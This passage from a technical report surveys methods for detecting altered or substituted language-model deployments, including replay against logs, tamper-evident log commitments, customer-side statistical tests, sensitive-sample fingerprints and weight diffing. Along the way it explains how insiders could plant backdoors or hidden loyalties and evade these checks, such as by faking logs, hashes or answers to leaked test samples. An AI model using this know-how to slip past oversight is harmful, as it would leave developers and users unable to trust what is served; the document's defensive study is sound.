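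Fingerprints show that the approved model processed the text but not that it wrote it, which is a serious weakness against insider threats. Someone could generate an answer with an altered model, then run the approved model over it and store valid fingerprints. A company that secretly uses a cheaper model to save money gains nothing from this trick, since it still has to run the expensive model, but an insider doesn't pay for the computing time and may not care. Token-DiFR would still catch the altered answer because it checks the choice of tokens.

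### Which changes researchers have tested

Karvonen and colleagues tested 4-bit and 8-bit weights, 8-bit storage of the model's working memory, a higher temperature, a narrower choice of tokens and a wrong seed. They also simulated a bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the top candidates. All of these are faults in how a service runs a model. The researchers didn't test fine-tuned weights, backdoors or secret loyalties.

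One accidental result suggests that replay can also detect a changed prompt. The team scored five public services that ran Llama 3.1 8B, and two of the three most divergent used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of their divergence.

An always-active loyalty might cause similar mismatches in ordinary conversations, but these results don't show how many. Lamerton and Roger's models, which barely differed from their originals on ordinary chat, would make a good test.

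### How an average hides a rare conversation

Suppose a share $q$ of conversations triggers a hidden behavior. If the average divergence per token is $D_1$ in those conversations and $D_0$ in all others, and conversations have similar lengths, the overall average is

$$\bar D = (1-q)D_0 + qD_1.$$

Suppose $q$ is 1 in 10,000 and $D_0$ is 0.001 nats, a small amount of numerical noise. Suppose also that $D_1$ is 3 nats in the triggered conversations. The altered system would then typically write tokens to which the reference model gave a probability of about 5 percent, and the text would be almost completely different. Yet the overall average would rise only from 0.001 to 0.0013 nats, below even a strict alarm threshold of 0.002.

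Adding up the divergence within each conversation makes the change obvious. Over 300 tokens, the total is 0.3 nats for an ordinary conversation and 900 nats for a triggered one. If the developer ranks conversations by their totals, a triggered one will rank first, provided the sample contains one. As with regression tests, the developer needs about 30,000 random conversations for a 95 percent chance of including one.

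Ranking is less effective if the tampering changes a single word. Suppose the altered system names a bank to which the reference model gave a 1 percent probability, and the rest of the answer is normal. That word has a surprise of 4.6 nats, which contributes only 0.015 nats to the per-token average of a 300-token answer. The word wouldn't stand out on its own either, because about one honest Llama token in a hundred had a surprise above 4.2 nats in Karvonen and colleagues' data, so an honest answer of this length would contain about three.

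A shared seed would help here, since the reference model would almost certainly have chosen a different word. Comparing meaning would also help if the developer grouped the results by topic. If the deployed system recommends one bank in 30 percent of conversations about loans and the reference model does so in 1 percent, a few dozen of these conversations are enough to notice the difference.

Karvonen and colleagues had a milder version of the problem with their simulated bug. For the mixture-of-experts model, the average score failed to detect random choices between the top two tokens. When they used only the most extreme 0.01 percent of scores, they detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

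### Choosing conversations and paying for the replay

A uniform sample gives little protection to small groups. A customer who accounts for one conversation in 10,000 would contribute about one conversation to a sample of 10,000, and an insider who altered only that customer's answers would probably escape detection. The developer can instead take a fixed number of conversations from each large customer, topic, region and group of servers. If a sample of 10,000 includes 200 conversations from each of 50 topics, a topic that makes up 0.5 percent of traffic contributes 200 conversations instead of about 50. To estimate rates for the whole service, the developer then has to weight each group by its share of traffic.

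Some traffic may be unavailable for replay. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, requests from other companies' software, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. These exclusions make sense for a forecast of typical behavior, but in a tampering check, an insider could avoid detection by confining the changes to excluded traffic. A customer with sensitive data might agree to a replay inside its own protected environment if only the scores left that environment.

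Replaying a sample of traffic has a modest computing cost. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generated text at a few dollars per million tokens. At that price, a daily replay of 10,000 conversations with 1,000 tokens each would cost tens of dollars. Replaying the 3 million conversations needed to find a one-in-a-million behavior would cost roughly $10,000. Comparing the meanings of responses costs more because a second model has to grade each pair, and human review is likely to be the main constraint.

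### Logs that an insider could alter

All of this depends on an accurate log. An insider who controls the log can delete the altered conversations, or replace each altered answer with one from the approved model and produce a perfect score.

One defense is to make the service commit to its record before anyone knows which requests will be replayed. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the service publishes a digest of the reference model in advance. With each answer, it also gives the user a short commitment to the raw scores from which it chose the tokens, so scores edited later would no longer match the commitment. Storing the scores takes about 1 kilobyte per token, but the service can delete them after a set period if the user hasn't asked for an audit. *IMMACULATE* argues that honest commitments are the best strategy for a service that cheats to save money, but this argument doesn't cover an insider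 with another motive.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model's internal computation. The provider records intermediate results and their digests, and a client recomputes selected blocks inside protected hardware. A substituted model or an invented output would cause a mismatch between the recorded and recomputed results in the blocks it affected.

More simply, a separate team can record a digest of each request and answer as they enter and leave the company's network. If the serving staff later rewrote an answer in the log, it would no longer match its digest. The developer can also send occasional requests from ordinary-looking accounts, keep the answers and check that the log contains exactly the same text. If an insider alters or deletes 1 percent of log entries regardless of who sent the request, 300 such checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at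 least one altered or missing entry.

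## Can outside customers detect a changed model?

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can only send text to the provider's API and receive text back. It can't examine traffic logs, random seeds or weight files. But it can ask the same questions as often as it likes and keep the answers, which is enough for a statistical test of whether the model has changed.

A customer can compare the model's current answers with answers it saved earlier. This works for any model but only reveals changes made since the customer began saving answers. If the model's weights are public, the customer can also run its own copy and compare the service's answers with that copy's. Compliance documents are a poor substitute for either method because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, they may describe a version that the provider no longer serves.

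### Comparing two samples of answers

Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the service today. The test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed:

$$H_0: \; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every tested prompt } x.$$

The customer collects answers from both versions, computes a number that measures how far apart the two samples are, and estimates how often chance alone would produce a number that large. In a permutation test, the customer pools the samples, splits them at random into two new groups, and recomputes the number, perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the $p$-value is 0.003, and the customer has good reason to reject $H_0$, the hypothesis that the versions answer alike. A large $p$-value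 is much weaker evidence that they do, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

Simpler checks don't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature 0 and compared the answers with those from their own copies of two open models. The answers never matched exactly. When asked to identify themselves, models could usually name their family and developer, but they answered questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5 percent of the time.

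### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the problem in this form. Their preferred test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

The distance between the two samples, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is then

$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}_{PP} + \overline{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\overline{k}_{PQ},$$

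where the bars are averages over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 percent of positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 8 percent. The distance is $0.12 + 0.12 - 2 \times 0.08 = 0.08$. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. Two different models can also score zero, because the count treats each position separately.

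In the main experiments, the models continued 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens for each answer. With about ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test detected quantized and watermarked versions with a median power of 77.4 percent. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference few customers would mind.

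Gao and colleagues' result on fine-tuning is more relevant to tampering. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia task. After one pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts nearly all the weights, so it affects the model's output even on subjects unrelated to the training examples.

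In the summer of 2024, three researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models. To allow for a legitimate choice of precision, they flagged only the endpoints that differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights, and 11 did. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this in their paper and state that no provider received the results before publication.

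### The Rank-Based Uniformity Test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, shifted most of the work to the customer's own copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, the customer:

1. Requests one answer from the service.
2. Generates 100 answers with the local copy.
3. Scores all 101 answers. The score comes from each token's rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens. The customer takes the logarithm of each rank and averages over the answer.
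4. Records the share of local answers that score below the service's answer, breaking ties at random.

If the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the local ones, the share is 0.73. When the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so the 100 shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1. An altered model that often picks words the original considered unlikely would produce too many shares near 1. To measure the unevenness, the test sorts the $n$ shares from smallest, $u_1$, to largest, $u_n$, and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

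$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

If the shares were perfectly evenly spaced, every term in the sum would be zero.

The prompts are real user questions from WildChat, partly because a provider could treat test queries differently from ordinary ones.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by an altered model from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. A useless test would average about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. The test averaged between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden system prompts that encouraged the model to ignore its safeguards, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit weights. For 8-bit weights, it averaged 0.049 on two of the three models, no better than chance.

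Text comparisons can easily mislead. The Gao test flagged Hugging Face's live Mistral endpoint every time, while the rank test rarely did. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the Gao test's flag rate fell to 21 percent.

The rank test needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

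### Tracking log probabilities

Some services return logprobs along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that these contain so much information that a single output token is enough. Their procedure is short:

1. Send the letter "x" and request one token, with the logprobs of the likeliest candidates. Services return between 5 and 20 of them.
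2. Repeat this ten times, because numerical noise shifts the values slightly.
3. At a later date, collect ten more replies in the same way.
4. Average each token's logprob within each set. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest logprob in that reply.
5. Average the absolute differences between the two sets.

With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as the two averages for token $i$, the statistic is

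$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.53 and another's from −1.20 to −1.13, then $S = (0.03 + 0.07)/2 = 0.05$. A permutation test on the 20 replies shows whether noise alone could explain this value.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 slightly altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table reports the AUC, the chance that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5. The price is for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's rates.

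| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking's advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, but it costs far less. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten replies takes ten hours. Logprob tracking could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half.

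Continuous monitoring needs a low false-alarm rate, and at such a rate even a test with an AUC of 0.9 can miss most changes on a single run. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test with that AUC for a given change will catch it in only about 10 percent of runs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If the change lasts, the test has many more chances to catch it, and larger samples also help.

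All three methods did poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them only about as far as one ordinary step. Chauvin and colleagues explain that LoRA confines the change to far fewer directions.

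But an insider couldn't rely on LoRA to escape detection. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA, and their test detected the result within one pass through 500 examples. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 100 times higher than TinyChange's. The size of the change seems to matter more than the technique, and an insider who wants a noticeable effect on behavior may need a fairly large change.

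### Four months of monitoring

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them among the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the service to match the published files.

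Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real changes to a model, because there was no ground truth to check them against. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

To avoid false alarms, the study flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means the probabilities of the returned tokens had typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7. This is a very large shift, so the count probably omits many smaller changes like those the method detected in TinyChange. It would also omit gradual changes, because the study compared each day only with the day before.

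The main practical limit is access to logprobs. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

### Prompts that leave a model undecided

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for border inputs, prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the raw score of token A exceeds that of token B by $d$, and other tokens are negligible, the model picks A with probability

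$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. The table shows what happens if a small change to the weights increases $d$ by 0.01.

| Prompt | Temperature | Probability of A before | Probability of A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied ($d = 0$) | 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| Tied ($d = 0$) | 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |
| Not tied ($d = 1$) | 1 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| Not tied ($d = 1$) | 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

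At a very low temperature, a change to the model turns the tied prompt's output from a coin toss into a near certainty, while the other prompt's output shows no detectable change. The paper proves more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for tied prompts and shrinks to zero for the rest.

Rounding and numerical noise make exact ties between a model's two most likely tokens common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. The customer finds tied prompts by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get different answers. This search found at least one on 102 of 131 endpoints. The customer then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later checks each with three new requests. An unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row on a tied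 prompt a quarter of the time, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would do so by chance about once in a thousand checks.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best text-only alternative needed $67 to reach 0.88. Hourly checks of the endpoints in the live study would have cost less, averaging $0.52 a year per endpoint.

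The live study checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that two other changes occurred because Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud similarly replaced a DeepSeek model, but no changelog from either company supports this. The study counted a change only if the old and new behavior each lasted at least four days, so it would not count an insider's change that lasted only an afternoon.

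### Changes that affect only some requests

These methods work with so few prompts because most changes to a model affect everything it does. New weights alter the response to "x" even if the developer was only trying to improve the model's French. A customer might therefore notice a backdoor without knowing its trigger, provided that someone planted it in the weights after the customer saved the reference answers. TinyChange contains no backdoors, though, so its results don't show how much one would change the responses to prompts without the trigger.

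An insider can avoid leaving any such trace by working outside the weights. Suppose someone adds a rule to the serving software that inserts an extra instruction whenever a user mentions a certain company. The model's responses to "x" and to all the Wikipedia extracts stay the same. Other customers' tests also can't detect a rule that applies only to one customer's account. In both cases the tested distributions are identical, so taking more samples wouldn't reveal the change. A customer can add test prompts on the topics it cares about, but it can't test another customer's account.

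A change that affects a random share of requests is detectable in principle, but the evidence fades quickly. If an altered model answers a share $q$ of requests, the distribution of answers is

$$Q = (1-q)P + q\,P_{\text{alt}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q - P = q\,(P_{\text{alt}} - P).$$

Because the MMD is a squared distance, it is multiplied by $q^2$ when only a fraction $q$ of requests is affected. If a fifth of requests are affected, only 4 percent of the signal remains, and the customer needs roughly 25 times as many samples. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit and full-precision Llama models, with a fifth coming from the 8-bit version, the Gao test's power fell to about 5 percent, no better than its false-alarm rate. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats small shares as the hard case that matters most commercially, because a provider can save money while leaving most answers unchanged.

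Faults don't always affect users at random. Anthropic's 2025 routing error repeatedly affected the same users, so a few customers' tests could have shown a strong difference while most showed none. Customers who shared their results would have had a better chance of detecting the error than any one customer alone, provided they examined each account's results separately instead of averaging them.

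### Why an alarm doesn't identify the cause

All of these tests check only whether two distributions differ. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately do not try to distinguish new weights from new chips or a new system prompt, arguing that any lasting change can matter to users. At one endpoint they monitored, the decoded tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

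*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two companies served the same large Qwen model, one with 16-bit weights and the other with 8-bit weights. Eight queries were enough to tell the services apart perfectly. But the companies presumably also used different engines and other software, so the result can't show that weight precision was responsible.

Customers who accuse a provider of switching models risk being wrong. According to *AgentProv* (2026), text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers that only add their own system prompts. *AgentProv* compares the model's choices of tools instead of its wording. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. In its test, which costs less than five cents, a model picks 250 times from short lists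 of things such as letters or colors. The test detected most substitutions among 16 models, but changes to settings could also trigger it when the model was the same.

If the test finds a difference, Miao and colleagues can compare the relay's answers with stored samples from a list of candidate models and name the closest match. This helps when a relay has secretly substituted a cheaper model. It is much less useful against an insider, because a privately altered version of the approved model won't be on anyone's list, and the closest match may well be the approved model itself.

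A test designed to ignore harmless differences may also miss malicious ones. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes tests that tell one model from another from those that look for changes in what the provider considers the same model. LLMmap, a test of the first kind, used eight queries to identify which of 42 model versions was responding, with more than 95 percent accuracy. Its designers wanted it to be insensitive to small changes, which can include malicious edits. A customer worried about tampering would do better with a more sensitive test, even though it would raise many alarms the customer couldn't explain.

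The customer needs information from the provider to explain those alarms. A dated changelog entry settled the Mistral case, which extra queries could not have done. Cai and colleagues favor attested hardware, which reduced throughput by less than 3 percent on a busy server in their tests, but a provider has to choose to offer it.

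## Can a few specially built queries reveal altered weights?

Unlike outside customers, a developer testing its own deployed system has the approved weights, so it can compute in advance which inputs would give a visibly different output if someone changed those weights slightly. These inputs are called sensitive samples. A small set of them, stored with the approved version's answers, is called a fragile fingerprint, because the deployed model's answers should stop matching the stored ones when the model changes.

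Much of the research on model fingerprints aims to help companies recognize stolen models even after the thief has modified them. Vasilakos (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, reports an ownership fingerprint that still identified models after fine-tuning, quantization, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging with other models. This robustness makes ownership fingerprints unsuitable for detecting tampering, because a good one would still match if an insider fine-tuned a backdoor into the approved model.

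### Finding inputs that react to small changes

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, had in mind a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud company and can afterward only send it images. Write $f(W, x)$ for the model's output on input $x$ with weights $W$. If someone adds a small change $\Delta$ to the weights, the output moves by approximately

$$f(W + \Delta, x) - f(W, x) \approx \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\,\Delta.$$

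The derivative records how far each output moves per unit of change in each weight. The customer doesn't know $\Delta$. But if it is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to the sum of the squared derivatives. The customer therefore looks for the input that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$v = \arg\max_x \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F^2.$$

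For example, a model $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ might have approved weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$ and take inputs between 0 and 1. Its derivatives with respect to the weights are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the sensitivity is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Sensitivity | Approved output | Change if both weights rise by 0.01 | Change if $w_1$ rises and $w_2$ falls by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0 |
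| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When both weights rise, the output for the input (1, 1) changes ten times as much as the output for (0.1, 0.1). When one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount, the effects cancel for both of these inputs, but the output for (1, 0) still changes. For any single input, some weight changes leave the output the same, so a fingerprint needs several inputs that are sensitive to different changes.

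He et al. focused on weight changes that a query misses because it doesn't activate the neurons involved. A neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative, in which case small changes to the weights that carry its output have no effect. To cover more neurons, the researchers built 100 candidate samples by adjusting the pixels of real images in small steps. They first picked the candidate that activated the most neurons, then repeatedly added the one that activated the most neurons not yet covered. In a face-recognition model, ten samples chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

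One test used a face-recognition model with a backdoor that misidentified anyone wearing a trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses. A single sensitive sample exposed the altered model 94.1 percent of the time and three did so every time, even though the customer saw only the name the model returned. In a traffic-sign model altered to misread stop signs, two sensitive samples caught essentially every alteration, while two ordinary images caught 10.6 percent. Cutting another classifier's weights from 32 bits to 8 was harder to detect, and reaching a 99.5 percent detection rate took six samples.

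These classifiers were small. He and colleagues reported no false alarms because they assumed an unaltered model always gives the same answer to the same image, and they didn't test a change of hardware. *SDBF* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, describes all the earlier methods as either too insensitive or requiring too much computation.

### ESF: a list of allowed tokens

An unaltered language model can return different tokens for the same prompt, which violates the assumption that its answers are fixed. The queries are also harder to build for language models than for image models, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can.

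Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, short for Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting, handled the variation by recording a set of acceptable answers. The procedure is:

1. Take an ordinary piece of text and adjust it to make the numbers entering the model's last layer as large as possible.
2. Build 2,500 samples this way and keep the 500 most sensitive.
3. Record the 50 tokens that the approved model considers most likely to come first in its answer to each sample.
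4. Send a sample to the deployed system and report a change if its first token isn't among the 50.

The first step works because the last layer computes each token's raw score as a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. If one of those numbers is $h_j$ and someone changes its weight by $\delta$, the score changes by $\delta h_j$, so the same edit has a larger effect when $h_j$ is larger. Bai and colleagues also argue, under some assumptions about the network, that samples sensitive to changes in the last layer are sensitive to changes in earlier layers. On two GPUs, the shortcut reduced the time to build a sample for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 17 minutes to 5.

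When testers use several samples, ESF picks ones that produce very different activations inside the model. For one backdoor, this raised the detection rate with two samples from 61.6 to 88.2 percent.

Only someone with the weights can build the samples, but anyone who can send text and read the reply can use them. Bai and colleagues imagine a trusted third party that stores the samples and gives them to testers.

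### RESF: comparing the pattern of answers

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, a second method from largely the same team, chose prompts by a different measure and queried each one repeatedly. For a small change to the weights, the KL divergence between the approved and altered models' next-token probabilities is about

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F(x)\,\Delta,$$

where the matrix $F(x)$ describes how strongly the probabilities respond to the weights. Computing the size of this matrix directly is expensive, so RESF uses a cheaper quantity that sets a lower limit on it, the gradient of the entropy $H(x)$ of the next token. The full objective is

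$$\max_x \; \lVert \nabla_W H(x) \rVert_2 - \lambda H(x).$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, favors prompts that the approved model answers nearly the same way every time, which reduces false alarms. The search first treats the prompt as a set of continuous numbers and then looks for real tokens that preserve the effect. Building 100 samples for a 7-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on two GPUs.

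A tester sends each sample up to 100 times and makes two checks. The first is for tokens outside the recorded list. If these tokens have a combined probability of 0.1 percent per query, the chance of seeing one in the first 11 queries is only about 1 percent, so the tester raises an alarm if one appears that early.

The second check compares the proportions of the listed tokens and allows for a change in temperature. If the approved probabilities are $p_i$, lowering the temperature turns them into

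$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \ge 1.$$

Suppose the approved model answers "Yes" 60 percent of the time, "Sure" 30 percent and "No" 10 percent. Setting the temperature so that $\beta = 2$ changes these to 78, 20 and 2 percent. "Yes" stays ahead of "Sure" at every temperature, so if 100 queries return "Sure" 60 times and "Yes" 30 times, a temperature change can't explain the result. The chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of poor fit, is 45 here, above the alarm threshold of about 14.5.

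A test that ignored temperature would often flag a changed setting as a changed model. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DistDNA* that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers slightly more, on average, than switching to another model from the same family.

### How often the samples caught altered models

Both teams tested the same five types of open model, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. To plant a backdoor, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned. The table gives detection rates in percent. It shows the range across the five models for one sample and the lowest rate on any model for five samples.

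| Alteration | ESF, one sample | ESF, five samples | RESF, one sample | RESF, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, all weights trained | 76–100 | 100 | 76–89 | over 99.9 |
| Backdoor, trained with LoRA | 63–87 | 99.8 | 35–55 | 96.4 |
| Weights cut to 8 bits | 43–66 | 99.2 | 38–82 | 97.0 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 56–81 | 99.6 | 62–86 | over 99.9 |

None of these detections required the tester to know the backdoor's trigger. This is an advantage over random test prompts, which are unlikely to include a rare trigger, but it holds only if the samples were built from weights that didn't already contain the backdoor.

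The optimized prompts also did much better than ordinary ones. On the smallest Qwen model, one RESF sample detected a backdoor trained into all the weights 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 23.7 percent for an unoptimized prompt under the same test. The older method from He and colleagues, adapted to treat the most likely token as a label, detected it 15.4 percent of the time. RESF could also detect changes from very short training runs. After ten steps on poisoned data, one sample detected the change 37.7 percent of the time and five samples detected it 98.8 percent of the time.

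The closest 2026 work on language models is the tied-prompt method from the last section, which Chauvin and colleagues designed to work without access to the weights.

### False alarms, quantization and hardware

ESF produced no false alarms when the service chose only among each model's 50 most likely tokens, because the allowed list contained all of them. When the service chose among 100, an unaltered model failed 11.2 percent of tests with one sample and 2.8 percent with five. For RESF, the false alarm rate with one sample ranged from 0.24 to 1.52 percent, depending on the model. Testing hourly at the 1.52 percent rate would produce about 133 false alarms a year, so staff would need to confirm each alarm with fresh samples.

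The lower rates with five samples are puzzling. ESF reports a change if any sample fails, so adding samples should raise the false-alarm rate. If the samples were independent, using five would produce a false alarm on an unaltered model about 45 percent of the time. Even if they were completely dependent, the rate couldn't drop below the single-sample rate of 11.2 percent. Bai and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. RESF's false-alarm rates also fall, from 1.52 to 0.54 percent on the smallest model, as its detection rates rise. A developer should measure the false-alarm rate on its own system before relying on either set of numbers.

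Both papers count quantization as tampering. A developer that built ESF samples from 16-bit weights and then served an approved 8-bit version would therefore get an alarm on more than 99 percent of five-sample tests. It could avoid this by building the samples from the 8-bit version instead.

Neither team reports testing a change of hardware or inference engine, so the effect on either method is unknown. They also didn't test mixture-of-experts models, which are the most affected by rounding errors. A developer could run every sample on each approved type of GPU and discard those with unstable answers. But samples that react to tiny weight changes may also react to tiny rounding errors, so this could remove some of the most useful ones.

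### What an alarm leaves open

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions triggered ESF almost as often as planting a backdoor did. With LoRA and one sample, the detection rates were 56 to 80 percent for harmless training and 63 to 87 percent for the backdoor. Both kinds of training change the weights, and the samples detect only that change. He and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their method can't distinguish a malicious change from a benign update either. The owner has to build a new fingerprint after every update.

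A passed test doesn't guarantee that the weights are intact either. The case for choosing sensitive inputs depends on the weight change pointing in a random direction, but an insider may choose the direction carefully. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a backdoor that altered so few weights that the model's top predictions on eight ordinary prompts stayed the same. Neither ESF nor RESF has been tested on an edit that narrow.

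Like the prompts in a regression suite, the samples have to stay secret. In one ESF experiment, an attacker who had half the samples adjusted the altered model to pass them, and the detection rate using a single leaked sample fell to zero. The samples the attacker hadn't seen remained almost as effective, so a developer should hold some in reserve.

The method mostly can't detect changes outside the weights. If engineers send the samples straight to the inference engine, without the system prompt, they can't detect changes to that prompt. If they include it, every approved edit to the prompt may also change the answers, so engineers would have to record new ones each time. They will also miss selective routing unless they send the samples from an affected account.

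### When a file hash isn't enough

Engineers who can read the served file on a machine they trust should compare its hash with the approved file's, because that comparison is exact. Even five sensitive samples can miss a change, and each new version needs a new set that takes hours to compute.

Sensitive samples are useful when the hash is in doubt. He and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could report the hash of the original file while serving another. An insider who administers the serving machines could do the same. The weights in memory may also be altered while the file on disk is intact. A query tests the weights in use on the machine that answers it. If engineers can address each server separately, ESF needs only five one-token answers from each, so checking 1,000 servers would take 5,000 short requests. The method also suits a developer whose model runs on another company's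 cloud without hardware attestation.

An administrator who would fake a hash might also try to fake the answers to these queries. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on image classifiers that making such queries more sensitive also makes them easier for a dishonest administrator to recognize and answer from an unaltered copy of the model. Shadow replay is less vulnerable to this because it uses requests that the system has already answered.

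The developer's own staff may not need specially built prompts if they can read the model's raw scores. He et al. needed fewer samples in most of their tests when the model's output was more detailed. On a deterministic engine, the scores for an ordinary prompt will often reveal a change. Sensitive samples are most clearly useful when the tester sees only text and the developer can supply prompts built from the weights.

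## What does comparing two versions' weights and behavior reveal?

When a hash or a sensitive sample shows that the deployed weights differ from the approved ones, the developer still has to find out what the change does. It has full copies of both versions, so it can compare their weights, internal activations and outputs. Researchers call this model diffing.

### Subtracting one weight file from the other

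A model stores its weights in tensors, blocks of numbers that are mostly matrices. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, has 32 layers with seven large matrices in each. For every matrix, an engineer can compute the relative size of the change,

$$r = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{dep}} - W_{\text{ref}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{ref}} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This gives 224 numbers and needs no test prompts.

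The pattern of differences across the weight matrices gives clues about how someone changed the model. If only one matrix differs, someone probably edited it directly. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all of them a little. LoRA is recognizable because the difference in each matrix it changes has low rank (eight in one common recipe). If every matrix differs by about one rounding step, the cause may be quantization, and the engineer should repeat the comparison with an approved copy in the same format.

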